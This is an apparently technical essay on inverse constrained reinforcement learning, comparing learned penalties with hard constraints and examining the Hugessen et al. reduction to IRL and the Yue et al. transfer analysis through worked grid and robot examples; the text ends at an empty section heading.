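In their appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics, where an action counts as dangerous if it leads to failure with a probability at or above a chosen threshold. The extension requires the probability of failure within H steps of a dangerous action, multiplied by γᴴ, to exceed that threshold. The required C grows without limit as this discounted probability approaches the threshold. But they also remark that the probability of failure within H steps cannot exceed the threshold even before discounting, so the condition, taken at face value, never holds.

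Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, obtain an even simpler rule for noiseless systems. A violation ends the episode, and the penalty only has to exceed the reward for reaching the goal. The rule works because a violator can no longer reach the goal. If entering the hazard ended the robot's trip, the robot would lose the goal reward of 14 and would prefer the muddy detour, which still returns 2. But the guarantee requires every safe trip to lose less reward along the way than the goal provides. In the example, that means fewer than 14 attempts, a limit the robot would exceed in deep enough mud.

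### The weight at which a learner stops

The example assumed that the learner stopped at a penalty of 5. Under maximum entropy IRL, demonstrations that never enter the hazard do not determine where the learner stops. If the choice between the detour and the certain hazard is treated as a single decision, the model gives the short route a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(w − 4)), where w is the penalty. When every demonstration takes the detour, raising w always makes the demonstrations more likely, so no finite w is best.

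The same thing happens in larger problems. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the gradient for a learned feasibility score like the one Anwar and colleagues train. In a state that no demonstrator visits, nothing raises the score, and training keeps lowering it as long as the current policy has any chance of going there.

In practice, something always stops the estimate of w from rising, and one possibility is that the researcher ends training. The gradient with respect to w equals the probability the model still assigns to the short route, so it shrinks as w rises. With gradient ascent starting from zero and a step size of 0.1, w passes 5 after about 80 updates, 8 after about 620, 10 after about 4,100 and 20 after nearly 90 million. A researcher who checks only whether the robot takes the detour has no reason to continue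 once w passes 5.

Regularisation also stops the weight w from growing. A standard way to discourage extreme values is to subtract ½kw² from the average log-likelihood of a demonstration. The best weight is then about 4.3 for k = 0.1, 6.6 for k = 0.01 and 8.7 for k = 0.001. The researcher presumably chose k without considering the mud, where the weight must exceed 8 to keep the robot out of the hazard. All three weights reproduce the demonstrations in the source environment, but only the last is large enough for the mud.

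Numerical clipping has the same effect. Liu, Luo and colleagues test a method that adds the logarithm of the learned score to the reward. In principle, a forbidden action has a score of zero and therefore an infinite penalty. But a neural network does not output an exact zero, and programmers often impose a small floor on the score to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With a floor of one in 100 million, the largest penalty for a single action is 18.4, which is less than the 20 that the short route requires at p = 0.2.

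If the demonstrator lapsed even once, the estimate would be finite without any of these methods. If one demonstration in 1,000 took the short route, for example, the most likely weight would be 4 + ln 999, or about 10.9.

So the margin by which a learned penalty exceeds its threshold depends on the step size, the regulariser or the floor used in training at least as much as on how bad the hazard is. An enforced hard constraint doesn't have this problem, provided the learned cost is positive for forbidden actions and exactly zero for permitted ones.

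### Using a huge weight

In theory, it is often reasonable to replace the learned weight with a very large one, such as a million. A larger weight shrinks the bound G/w, and increasing it above the threshold does not reduce reward. Penalties have also worked well within a single environment. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods found controllers that satisfied the constraints and outperformed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that enforces them. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports that a fixed weight of 5 in an exact penalty worked well across different tasks, even though the largest multiplier was intractable to estimate.

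A large penalty makes learning harder because the agent has to estimate returns from samples. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) warn in *CSPO* that large penalty coefficients amplify the variance of gradient estimates and can make policies overly conservative. With p = 0.01 and a weight of 1,000, a trip along the short route returns 10 on 99 occasions out of 100 and −990 on the other. The standard deviation is about 100, so the agent needs about 10,000 trips to estimate the average return with a standard error of about 1. With far fewer trips, it can't reliably detect a difference of a few steps between routes.

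Rescaling the objective helps only partly. Belouadah and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that divides the objective by 1 + λ, which stops the gradient from becoming enormous. But when the multiplier λ is 1,000, this also cuts the reward's contribution to about a thousandth, and the agent learns its actual task slowly.

Experiments show this slowdown. When Thomas and colleagues increased C by hand, their agents violated the constraint less often but gained reward more slowly. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for entering lava in a small grid where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Small penalties left the agents unsafe, and large ones lengthened training. Their own algorithm computes the penalty from the agent's running estimates of the best and worst achievable returns, so the penalty doesn't have to be picked by hand and adapts to each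 environment instead of staying fixed.

The penalty function also matters. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) describes a penalty on the squared excess as prone to rapid oscillation when its weight is large and to serious constraint violation when its weight is small. According to Belouadah and colleagues, smooth penalties like this one generally become exact only as the weight goes to infinity.

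Enforcing a hard constraint with a Lagrange multiplier does not avoid the numerical problems of a large penalty. When the budget is zero, the cost can never fall below it, so the usual update can raise λ but never lower it. If the agent keeps violating the constraint while it explores, λ keeps growing and becomes a huge penalty itself. The advantage over a fixed penalty is that violations in the target environment determine how large λ gets.

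### When every route carries some risk

Huge penalties are also commonly criticized for making agents too cautious. Suppose the short route enters the hazard with probability 0.01, the detour enters it with probability 0.001, and the robot can also stay at home for a return of 0 and no risk. With a penalty weight of 1,000, the detour scores 5 and the other two options score 0, so the robot takes the detour. With a weight of 10,000, the detour scores −4 and the short route −90, so the robot stays at home.

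An enforced hard constraint also keeps the robot at home, since that is the only option without risk. The results match because any penalty weight above the threshold (here 6,000) reproduces the hard constraint exactly. If it seems absurd that a delivery robot never leaves home, the problem is the risk budget of zero. With a budget of 0.001, the robot would take the detour every time.

If the robot can't stay at home, both remaining routes carry some risk, so no policy meets a budget of zero and the constrained problem has no solution. This is common when the dynamics are noisy enough that every action has some small chance of going wrong. A penalty still ranks the two routes. The robot takes the short route if the weight is below 4 / 0.009, or about 444, and the detour if it is above.

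A large enough penalty therefore makes the robot choose the least risky route available. Nangue Tasse and colleagues define safety as minimising the probability of harm, so their definition still applies when that probability can't be zero. But at a penalty weight of one million, the robot would give up as much as 100 units of reward to reduce its risk by one in 10,000. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to lead to poor policies when an agent can't guarantee safety, and recommend a constraint with a positive risk budget instead.

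Practical constrained solvers keep running when the problem has no solution. In CPO, as Belouadah and colleagues describe it, if no small policy update would satisfy the constraint, the algorithm ignores the reward and takes a step that reduces the cost. In the example, that would eventually lead to the detour. But the algorithm's designers added this rule, which is not part of the constrained problem.

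With a Lagrangian solver, λ grows forever. Ramirez and colleagues consider this a useful diagnostic, since it often means that no solution can satisfy the constraint. The designer can then look for the smallest achievable risk, 0.001 here, and use it as the budget. A fixed penalty provides no such warning. With a weight of 400, the robot takes the short route, which has ten times the smallest achievable risk, and its training looks like that of any agent that has found its optimum.

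## The proof that learning a constraint is a case of learning a reward

In a single environment, a penalty of the right size can have the same effect as a constraint, so a learner with only one environment to explain could learn the penalty instead of the constraint. Hugessen and colleagues proved in 2024 that this loses nothing under certain conditions, and that learning the penalty is then ordinary IRL. Their proof starts from a game that Konwoo Kim and colleagues described a year earlier in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*.

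### A game over costs, multipliers and policies

Write πE for the demonstrator's policy and F for the class of cost functions that the learner considers. Kim and colleagues look for a policy π that solves

minimise J(πE, r) − J(π, r), subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(πE, c) for every c in F

The learner should earn as much reward as it can while being at least as safe as the demonstrator under every cost function in the class. It may end up safer than the demonstrator, earn more reward, or both. The demonstrator's own cost J(πE, c) serves as the budget, so nobody has to supply one.

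Attaching a multiplier to the constraint gives a game:

max over c in F, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π of { J(πE, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc) }

The braces contain the demonstrator's lead over the learner under the penalised reward. The policy player minimises this lead, while c and λ are chosen to maximise it. Since the policy player can always copy the demonstrator, the minimum lead is never above zero, and it is zero when no policy outscores the demonstrator. So if the class contains a suitable cost function, solving the game means finding a penalty λc under which the demonstrator is optimal.

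In each round, an inner loop solves the constrained problem for the current cost function. The algorithm then proposes the cost function that best separates the policies found so far from the demonstrator. Kim and colleagues judge these proposals by their regret, which is how much better the best single cost function, chosen in hindsight, would have separated the policies from the demonstrator. If the regret averages ε̄ per step in a task of T steps, at least one proposal leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and exceeds the demonstrator's true cost by at most ε̄T. As the number of rounds grows, ε̄ goes to zero. The guarantee requires F, the set of candidate cost functions, to be convex and compact, which keeps the costs bounded.

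In simulation, the method recovered a speed limit and a position limit for a four-legged robot when the researchers allowed only linear functions of speed or position. They list the inner loop's heavy computation as a limitation. Simple updates of λ also tend to oscillate, so they used a damping scheme from control engineering.

### Folding the multiplier into the cost

Hugessen and colleagues noticed that the multiplier matters when someone hands the agent a cost function at an arbitrary scale. A learner that chooses the cost function itself can choose one that already has the right scale. The first half of their theorem makes this precise. Suppose that whenever c is in F, λc is in F too, for every λ ≥ 0. Then the game above has the same value as

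max over c in F, min over π of { J(πE, r − c) − J(π, r − c) }

*Proof.* The original game allows λ = 1, and with λ = 1 it is the merged game, so its value is at least as high. For the other direction, take any pair of c and λ in the original game. The function λc is itself in F, so the merged game can use it as its cost function and reach the same value. Neither value can therefore exceed the other. ∎

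The argument uses no property of the rewards, the policies or the dynamics. Hugessen and colleagues assume that F is a convex cone, but this half of the proof uses only the scaling property of a cone, not convexity.

In the two-route example, the demonstrator takes the short route on half of the trips and slips on one trip in ten. With a penalty of w per slip, the demonstrator scores 8 − 0.1w, while the best policy scores 10 − 0.2w or 6, whichever is higher. The demonstrator's score minus the best policy's score is −2 at w = 0, −1 at w = 10, zero at w = 20 and −1 again at w = 30. The merged game therefore has a single solution, w = 20, which is the optimal multiplier for a cost of 1 per slip.

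Under the hard constraint, the solution is not unique, because the lead is zero for every w at or above the threshold of 4. A learner that starts with a low penalty and raises it only while some policy outscores the demonstrator will stop at 4, which is too low for the mud.

### From the merged game to inverse reinforcement learning

Written in the same notation, the IRL game between a policy player and a reward player is

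min over π, max over f of { J(πE, f) − J(π, f) }

This resembles the merged game with f = r − c, but the minimum and the maximum are in the opposite order. The second half of the theorem shows that the order doesn't matter when rewards and costs are linear. Linear here means that each function has the form f(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(s, a), where the features φᵢ are fixed numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a state and action, and the weights wᵢ can be any real numbers.

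Let ψ(π) be the list of expected discounted totals of the features under a policy π. Then J(π, f) is the weighted sum of these totals, and the demonstrator's lead becomes

(w_r − w_c) · (ψ(πE) − ψ(π))

where w_r and w_c are the weights of the reward and the cost. This is linear in the cost weights and linear in ψ(π). Sion's minimax theorem allows the minimum and the maximum to trade places in such a game, provided that the possible values of ψ(π) form a convex and compact set. After the swap, the IRL game is the merged game. Linear functions remain linear when multiplied by λ, so by the first half of the theorem the merged game has the same value as the original one.

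The convexity step in the published proof is flawed. It treats the set of possible feature totals as the product of the ranges of the individual totals, which is generally wrong. For example, the share of trips on the short route can be anything from 0 to 1, and so can the share on the detour, but the two must add up to 1. The conclusion still holds if the policy class includes all randomised policies, because the average of two occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy.

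The theorem's claim that any solution of the IRL game solves the constrained game holds if "solution" means an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its choice. If the learner's policy matches the demonstrator's, the lead is zero for every penalty, including a penalty of 5 per slip in the two-route example. But at 5, a policy that always takes the short route would outscore the demonstrator by 1.5, so the learner could gain by switching to it, and the equilibrium condition excludes this penalty.

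The game also has a degenerate equilibrium. Since the reward r belongs to the same class as the costs, the learner can choose c = r. The corrected reward is then zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, and the game reaches its best possible value. Ordinary IRL has the same degenerate solution. Requiring the cost to be nonnegative, and zero wherever the demonstrator goes, would usually rule it out. The first half of the theorem would still apply, because such costs are closed under scaling, but the second half assumes that costs can be negative.

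### Where the conditions fail

The kind of classifier that Anwar and colleagues train is not closed under scaling, because its cost never exceeds 1. With a penalty of at most 1 per slip, the short route still scores at least 9.8, and the robot always takes it. A separate multiplier of 20 makes up for this limit, so removing the multiplier requires a cost function with no upper bound. A neural network with a linear last layer works, because multiplying that layer's weights by λ multiplies the output by λ.

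Removing the ceiling also removes the compactness that Kim and colleagues need. Suppose the learner is slightly less safe than the demonstrator under some cost function in F. Multiplying that function by a million, which is now allowed, makes the gap a million times as large. The best cost function in hindsight can then beat the proposed ones by any amount, so the bound ε̄T becomes infinite. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that deep networks often fall outside the theory anyway. That is a fair defence of the method in practice, but the earlier safety guarantee doesn't carry over to the reduction.

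The budget is harder to keep track of. The demonstrator's lead in the original game can be rearranged as

[J(πE, r) − J(π, r)] + λ[J(π, c) − J(πE, c)]

so the budget J(πE, c) sits in the second bracket. It is still there after the merger, but the learner's output is only the function c. In the two-route example, the demonstrator pays 20 × 0.10 = 2 in penalties per trip on average. Someone who receives the corrected reward without this number cannot tell how much slipping the demonstrator tolerated. A single merged function also cannot replace the separate multipliers that Kim and colleagues give to different tasks sharing one constraint.

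Every J in the theorem is an expectation under a single set of transition dynamics, so the learned penalty can change when the environment does. If the same demonstrator faced a slip probability of 0.15 and used the whole budget, the merged game would yield a penalty of 26.7 per slip, and in the mud it would yield 40. The theorem holds in each environment separately, but its proof doesn't imply that a solution in one is also a solution in another.

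### Five robots with a reason to break the rule

Hugessen and colleagues tested the reduction on five simulated robots from the benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues. Each robot earns reward for moving or balancing, and a constraint forbids part of the track. The designers chose the rewards and limits so that an agent unaware of the constraint tends to break it. For example, the Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, runs backwards more easily than forwards but must not go beyond −3 on the x-axis. The demonstrations come from agents trained with the true constraint.

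The comparison includes two earlier methods from the benchmark, MECL and GACL. MECL is a version of Anwar and colleagues' method, with a classifier and a Lagrange multiplier. GACL, an adversarial method, trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator from the learner and adds the logarithm of the classifier's score to the reward. GACL therefore already learns a penalty, without a multiplier. The benchmark's own results over 100 test runs show how much room there was for improvement. They also cover VICRL, which learns a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single constraint.

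| Robot | Allowed positions | Violation rate, GACL | Violation rate, MECL | Violation rate, VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | x ≥ −3 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | x ≥ −3 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | x ≥ −0.015 | 100% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | x ≥ −3 | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | x ≤ 0.5 | 42% | 88% | 59% |

A low violation rate can mean that an agent does very little. On the Walker, GACL never broke the constraint but earned less than a quarter of MECL's reward. On a highway-driving task in the same benchmark, it had the lowest violation rate and by far the lowest reward. Liu, Luo and colleagues attribute this to adding penalties directly to the reward.

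Hugessen and colleagues therefore report two measures. The violation rate is the share of episodes with at least one violation, and the feasible reward is what the agent earns in an episode before its first violation. They trained each method for 5 million steps with five random seeds and averaged the results over the last 50 test episodes. For their own method they tuned only the learning rate of the cost function, choosing between two values for each robot.

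Their basic version, IRL-Base, learns a cost with a linear output, clips it to the range 0 to 20 and rescales the rewards. It broke the constraint less often than MECL, and the difference was statistically significant on three of the four summary statistics. Its feasible reward was also generally higher than MECL's, but not always significantly. Its feasible reward did not differ significantly from GACL's, though it generally had fewer violations.

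Clipping breaks the theorem's scaling condition, as Hugessen and colleagues point out. They expect the rescaled rewards to keep the necessary penalties within range. An improved version, IRL-Plus, drops the clipping and makes three changes:

- The output layer allows any positive cost and discourages negative ones, and the training objective discourages costs in places the demonstrator visits.
- Separate networks estimate the future reward and the future cost. The reward function never changes during training while the learned cost does, so one network can stay stable as the other adapts.
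- The algorithm periodically resets the last layer of the network that estimates future costs, because networks tend to cling to what they learned early in training.

IRL-Plus had a significantly higher feasible reward than MECL on all four statistics, and a significantly lower violation rate on all but one. It also beat GACL on nearly every statistic except the median.

The first change produced most of the gain over IRL-Base, especially on the Walker, with a small and statistically insignificant rise in violations. The other two changes, separate networks and resets, helped slightly when combined, but neither helped alone. Separate networks without resets slightly lowered the feasible reward, and resets without separate networks slightly raised the violation rate.

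The first change discourages any cost where the demonstrator goes. This makes sense under a hard constraint, since the demonstrator never incurs a cost, but under a soft constraint it pushes the learner away from the correct penalty. In the two-route example, if the learner subtracts the demonstrator's average squared cost per trip times 0.1, the coefficient used in the experiments, the best penalty falls from 20 per slip to 5. At 5, the robot always takes the short route. The experiments could not reveal this problem because all five robots have position limits that a demonstrator can obey completely.

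### When some of the demonstrations are unsafe

Earlier evidence had favoured keeping the multiplier when the demonstrator sometimes breaks the rule. Liu, Luo and colleagues tested Half-Cheetah data in which 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the trajectories violated the constraint. They found GACL particularly vulnerable and MECL the most robust of the methods they compared, although MECL also got much worse at 80 per cent.

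Hugessen and colleagues repeated the test with IRL-Plus. GACL earned no feasible reward at any of the three levels. IRL-Plus earned more than MECL at all three, though the difference was significant at only one, the 20 per cent level, and both methods had violation rates near zero. So GACL's failure seems to come from how it learns its penalty and not from the lack of a multiplier. The evidence covers one robot, and the results for IRL-Plus varied a lot between runs.

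### How far the comparison supports the reduction

Besides the multiplier, the two sides of the main comparison differ in their training algorithm. Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored past experience. MECL and GACL used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from fresh experience and often needs more of it. To remove this difference, the researchers tried to rebuild MECL with SAC. They tested six combinations of learning rates for 3 million steps each, but none worked consistently across the robots. Kim and colleagues had made SAC work in a similar method, but they used additions that Hugessen and colleagues did not, such as periodic training to copy the demonstrator.

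They conclude that some forms of IRL can compete with ICRL, but they do not claim that IRL is always better. The results for individual robots support this caution. On three of the five robots, at least one of their five variants had a clearly higher feasible reward than MECL and a similar violation rate. On the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped on both measures. Picking the best of five variants for each robot also makes it easier to find one that beats MECL.

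MECL was also not the strongest baseline available. In the original benchmark, VICRL had a lower violation rate than MECL on every robot except the Ant and a higher feasible reward on every robot except the Walker. Hugessen and colleagues left VICRL out because its Bayesian approach goes beyond the question they were studying. That is reasonable for testing whether the multiplier is necessary, but it leaves open how their method compares with the best constraint learner on these tasks. The experiments do show that removing the multiplier does not necessarily make a method worse at reproducing safe behaviour in the environment where it learned.

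Hugessen and colleagues trained and tested every agent under the same dynamics, so their experiments provide no evidence about other environments. They note that their learned function could serve as a constraint in a new task, with a new multiplier, but they did not try it. Earlier work on ICRL had included such tests. Besides the transfers by Anwar and colleagues, *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how cost functions learned on the Ant, a four-legged robot, performed on an Ant with two disabled legs. The new agents were trained with a constrained method. The functions learned by GACL led to much lower rewards and many more violations than those learned by the paper's own method.

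### What became of the reduction

A follow-up blog post, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, applies the merged game to small robot cars in Duckietown, an autonomous-driving research platform. The known reward is speed, and the learner must infer a penalty for leaving the right-hand lane. The post describes the learned function as a reward "correction" and explicitly rules out a sigmoid output, the bounded output that earlier classifiers used.

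In simulation, cars trained with the corrected reward drove well and stayed in the lane more than cars trained on speed alone. On a large loop, they spent nearly twice as much time in the lane. A hand-designed reward and IRL without any known reward kept the cars in the lane more reliably but hardly moved them forward. Knowing part of the reward helped, but the penalty still had to balance speed against lane-keeping, and the cars still sometimes left the lane.

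The team then ran the best policy from the small loop on a real car, where it made a few successful turns. The real car's dynamics differ from the simulator's, but this tested only the finished policy, because the car did not learn a new one from the corrected reward under the new dynamics. An agent that does learn a new policy can discover that breaking the rule now earns more reward, as the robot in the mud does, whereas a finished policy keeps the behavior it has already learned.

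Researchers have not generally replaced constrained learning with the merged version. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still uses Kim and colleagues' game, with a classifier as the constraint and a constrained problem in the inner loop. It aims to learn a control barrier function, which a controller can use to keep a system inside a safe region.

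In their 2026 work on multi-objective constraint inference, Shah and colleagues instead use IRL to infer each demonstrator's preferences as a reward function, and they keep the shared constraints as a separate list of forbidden states. In their grid experiment, both learned reward functions gave water a negative weight, and the method also put the water tiles on the forbidden list, so it represented the avoidance of water as both a penalty and a prohibition. The paper doesn't draw on the reduction, and its good results are not evidence for or against merging rewards and constraints.

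Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite the reduction among the methods that rely on exploration in the environment. Their own method keeps the multiplier separate for a reason that the merged game does not address. They represent the constraint as a function that must stay at or below zero, with a multiplier for each time step. At the optimum, the multiplier is zero wherever the demonstrator is inside the limit, and it can be positive only at the limit, where the function is zero. The product of the function and the multiplier is therefore zero at every step of an optimal demonstration, so a learner that kept only the product's values could not distinguish a demonstrator at the limit from one far from it.

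None of this work contradicts the theorem, which does not cover new dynamics. In 2025, Yue and colleagues examined whether a constraint incorporated into the reward still works after the environment changes.

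## What happened when learned penalties were moved to new environments

In a 2025 ICLR paper, Yue and colleagues compare two ways of learning from the same demonstrator. One is ICRL, and the other is reward correction, which drops the multiplier as Hugessen and colleagues proposed. The paper concludes that a reward correction takes fewer samples to learn, but that a cost function is safer to transfer to a target environment. For hard constraints, the safety conclusion almost follows from the definitions. The experiments support it, but they provide little evidence about new dynamics because the rewards change in all of them.

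### Which corrections and costs fit a demonstrator

Many reward corrections fit the same demonstrations, and so do many cost functions, so a comparison of two algorithms could reflect which solution each one happens to return. To avoid this, Yue and colleagues describe the complete set of solutions for each approach, an idea that Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues introduced for IRL in 2021.

The descriptions use the action value Q(s, a), which is the expected discounted total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. V(s) is the expected total if the policy also chooses the first action. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much the agent expects to gain by deviating from the policy once. Action values for costs are defined the same way.

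A correction Δr is feasible if no single deviation from the demonstrator's policy has a positive advantage under the reward r + Δr. A cost function is feasible if it meets three conditions in every state:

- The demonstrator's own actions neither raise nor lower the expected cost.
- If the demonstrator avoids an action that has a positive reward advantage, that action raises the expected cost.
- If the demonstrator avoids an action that has no such advantage, that action does not raise the expected cost.

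The middle condition uses the known reward to reveal the constraint, as in the cartoon with the lion. The last condition stops the learner from forbidding actions that the demonstrator had no reason to take, although the demonstrator would be optimal without this condition. The conditions apply to hard constraints, and to soft ones only if the demonstrator's policy is deterministic, so they don't cover the demonstrator who takes the short route on half of the trips.

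They do cover the version of the two-route example in which the short route always enters the hazard and the budget is zero. In that version, any positive cost on the hazard is feasible, but a penalty on it is feasible only if it is at least 4. A bonus of 4 on the detour is also feasible, since the definition doesn't require corrections to be negative.

### Why a cost function takes more samples

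In the theoretical comparison, the learner can query any state and action. Each query returns a sampled next state and an action that the demonstrator would take in the queried state. The learner queries every pair equally often and uses the results to estimate the transition dynamics and the demonstrator's policy, from which it computes an estimated feasible set. Yue and colleagues measure the error by the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets, which is the farthest that any member of either set lies from the other set.

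Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, R the largest reward, and d the error that the learner is willing to accept. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples is at most

4γ²R²SA / [(1 − γ)⁴d²] for reward correction, and

γ²σ²SA / [(1 − γ)⁶d²] for ICRL.

The quantity σ grows with the largest reward and the largest cost, and as the smallest positive reward advantage shrinks. Apart from σ, the bounds differ mainly by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². This is about 11 for γ = 0.7, 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

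The extra factor comes from the reward advantages. Learning corrections only requires the demonstrator's behavior to be optimal under the corrected reward, but learning costs also requires working out which avoided actions would have earned more, because only those need a cost. An advantage depends on rewards far into the future, so a small error in the estimated transition probabilities builds up over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps and multiplies the error in the learned cost by another 1/(1 − γ). Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so compensating for this factor takes 1/(1 − γ)² times as many samples.

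Both results are upper bounds, which weakens the comparison. They guarantee that a certain number of samples is enough, but without a lower bound, a larger upper bound for ICRL doesn't prove that ICRL needs more samples. The accuracy d also measures error in rewards in one formula and error in costs in the other. Since the size of a cost doesn't matter under a hard constraint, even a large error in a learned cost can be harmless.

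In the paper's experiments, the reward correction did learn faster than ICRL, with its rewards and costs settling sooner in the source environments. This adds to Hugessen and colleagues' case for dropping the multiplier, at least for someone who will only use the source environment.

### Where a learned prohibition still applies

Yue and colleagues must assume that the target environment resembles the source to draw any conclusions about safety there. They assume that at least one state-action pair has a positive reward advantage over the demonstrator's behaviour in both environments. Such an action must break the constraint in both, since otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. The set of all such pairs is the overlap.

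Their Lemma 5.2 states that under a hard constraint, a feasible cost function learned in the source keeps the agent from taking any action in the overlap. The proof is that if the estimation error is small enough, any such action has a positive learned cost, and a budget of zero rules out any policy that might incur a positive cost.

Most of this follows directly from the assumptions. Enforcing a budget of zero rules out any positive cost, whatever the dynamics or reward, and the overlap contains only actions that are forbidden in both the source and the target. The lemma does not cover hazards that exist only in the target, or hazards that the demonstrator had no incentive to approach in the source. It also allows the learned constraint to forbid actions needlessly, a problem the paper addresses separately by bounding the lost reward.

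The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the learned cost is positive for the forbidden action itself, but the conditions for a feasible cost function only require the action to raise the expected cost, which may be incurred later. Suppose the whole lower bridge in the cartoon with the lion is off limits, but the learner has placed the cost only at the far end. In the source, stepping onto the bridge leads to the far end, so this cost function is feasible. If the bridge in the target has an exit halfway along, the agent can step onto it and leave without incurring the learned cost.

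A learner that puts the cost on the forbidden action itself avoids this gap. The lemma is correct for such a learner, and it captures a real difference between a constraint and a penalty, since a large enough reward can always outweigh a penalty.

### How changes in the environment outweigh a correction

The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the simplest example. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 but crosses a forbidden state, and the next shortest earns 9. A demonstrator takes the longer path, and a penalty of slightly more than 1, written 1 + η, is enough to make an agent do the same. In a new environment, the longer path earns only 9 − 2η. The forbidden path earns 10 − (1 + η) = 9 − η after the penalty, which is more, so the agent takes it. An agent with an enforced constraint still takes the longer path.

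The survey attributes this to a different reward function. The paper opens its argument with a nearly identical pair of paths, which earn 2 and 1, but changes both the rewards and the dynamics. In both examples, the penalty exceeds what was needed by an arbitrarily small amount, so a correspondingly small change is enough to make it fail. A penalty of 5 in the survey's example would keep working until the longer path earned less than 5.

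Theorem 5.3 of the paper is a general version. Let Q be the action values under the corrected reward in the source, where the demonstrator follows π. Let Q′ be the values in the target, where the demonstrator's policy is π′. Treating policies and dynamics as matrices, the source values satisfy (I − γPπ)Q = r + Δr, and the target values satisfy the same equation with r′, P′ and π′. Solving the source equation for Δr and substituting it into the target equation gives

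Q′ − Q = (I − γP′π′)⁻¹ [ (r′ − r) + γ(P′ − P)π′Q + γP(π′ − π)Q ]

The bracket contains a reward shift from the new reward function, a transition shift from actions leading to different states, and a policy shift from the demonstrator behaving differently afterwards. The inverse matrix in front adds up each shift over the discounted future. The correction Δr is the same in both environments, so it cancels and does not counteract any of these shifts.

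According to the theorem, the correction leads to unsafe behaviour if, in some state, the value of a forbidden action rises relative to every permitted action by more than the margin by which it trailed in the source. Each new value is the old value plus its shift, so this just means that the forbidden action now has the highest value. The theorem therefore does not show how often a correction fails, but separating the old values from the shifts makes it possible to ask which change caused a particular failure.

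In the muddy version of the two-route example, where the short route always enters the hazard, the change in dynamics causes the learned penalty to fail. The reward function is the same as before and the demonstrator still takes the detour, so only the transitions have changed. With a penalty of 5, the mud lowers the detour's value by 4, which is more than its earlier advantage of 1 over the short route.

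The expected costs of actions shift in the same way, but without the reward term. On a conference poster, Yue and colleagues mark the cost function as safe and the correction as unsafe under a hard constraint. Under a soft constraint, a change in either rewards or transitions can disrupt the correction, while only a change in transitions can disrupt the cost function. For soft constraints, then, they claim an advantage for the cost function when the rewards change, but not when the dynamics do.

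### A penalty of 3 on a small grid

The paper works through one case by hand, on a grid two squares wide and five squares high. A robot starts in the bottom left corner and earns 10 for reaching the top left corner. The middle square of the left column is forbidden. The discount factor is 0.7, and every move succeeds. On the square just below the forbidden one, the robot chooses between going up through it and going around it through the right column.

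From the forbidden square, the goal is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so without a penalty, going up from the decision square is worth 0.7 × 7 = 4.9. Going right leads to a square from which the goal is worth 0.7³ × 10 = 3.43, so going right is worth 0.7 × 3.43 = 2.401. A penalty on the forbidden square must be at least 4.9 − 2.401 = 2.499 to keep the robot out. Yue and colleagues use a penalty of 3, so going up is worth 4.9 − 3 = 1.9.

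In the target environment, the goal is worth 20. The decision square and three squares in the right-hand column also become noisy, with a 30 per cent chance of a random move. The robot carries over the penalty of 3. Going up is now worth −3 + 0.7 × 14 = 6.8, and going right is worth 0.7 × 5.78 = 4.046, so the robot enters the forbidden square. (Going up has gained 4.9 and going right 1.645, a difference of 3.255, well above the original margin of 0.501. The paper prints 3.701 for this difference, which is also well above the margin.)

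The reward and the dynamics both changed, and the paper doesn't separate their effects. The effect of doubling the reward alone is easy to calculate, since it doubles every value except the penalty. The effect of the noise alone can be roughly estimated from the paper's figures. The first square of the detour is worth 5.78 when the goal is worth 20, so it should be worth about 2.9 when the goal is worth 10, and going right should be worth about 2.0.

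| Environment | Value of going up | Value of going right | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Noise only (estimate) | 1.9 | about 2.0 | about 2.9 |
| Doubled reward only | 6.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Both | 6.8 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

The doubled reward is enough to reverse the robot's choice, and the noise alone probably is not. The estimate is too rough to be certain, because the two values are close and halving 5.78 ignores the few times a random move takes the robot into the forbidden square.

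The noise raises the penalty needed, as the earlier analysis of thresholds would predict. A penalty of 2.7 would have worked equally well in the source, where going up would have been worth 2.2 and going right 2.4. With the noise and the original reward, the value of going right would drop to about 2.0, and the robot would go up. So the example can show a failure caused by the dynamics only for penalties between about 2.5 and 2.9, and Yue and colleagues chose 3.

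The calculation also treats the move from the decision square in the target environment as certain, although that square is one of the noisy ones. If a random move there can go up, a robot that always chooses to go right will sometimes land on the forbidden square. Going up the other column first doesn't remove the risk, because a random move there can push the robot back onto the decision square. No route to the goal would then meet a budget of zero, so a strictly enforced constraint would keep the robot from reaching the goal.

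### Four grids and a simulated cheetah

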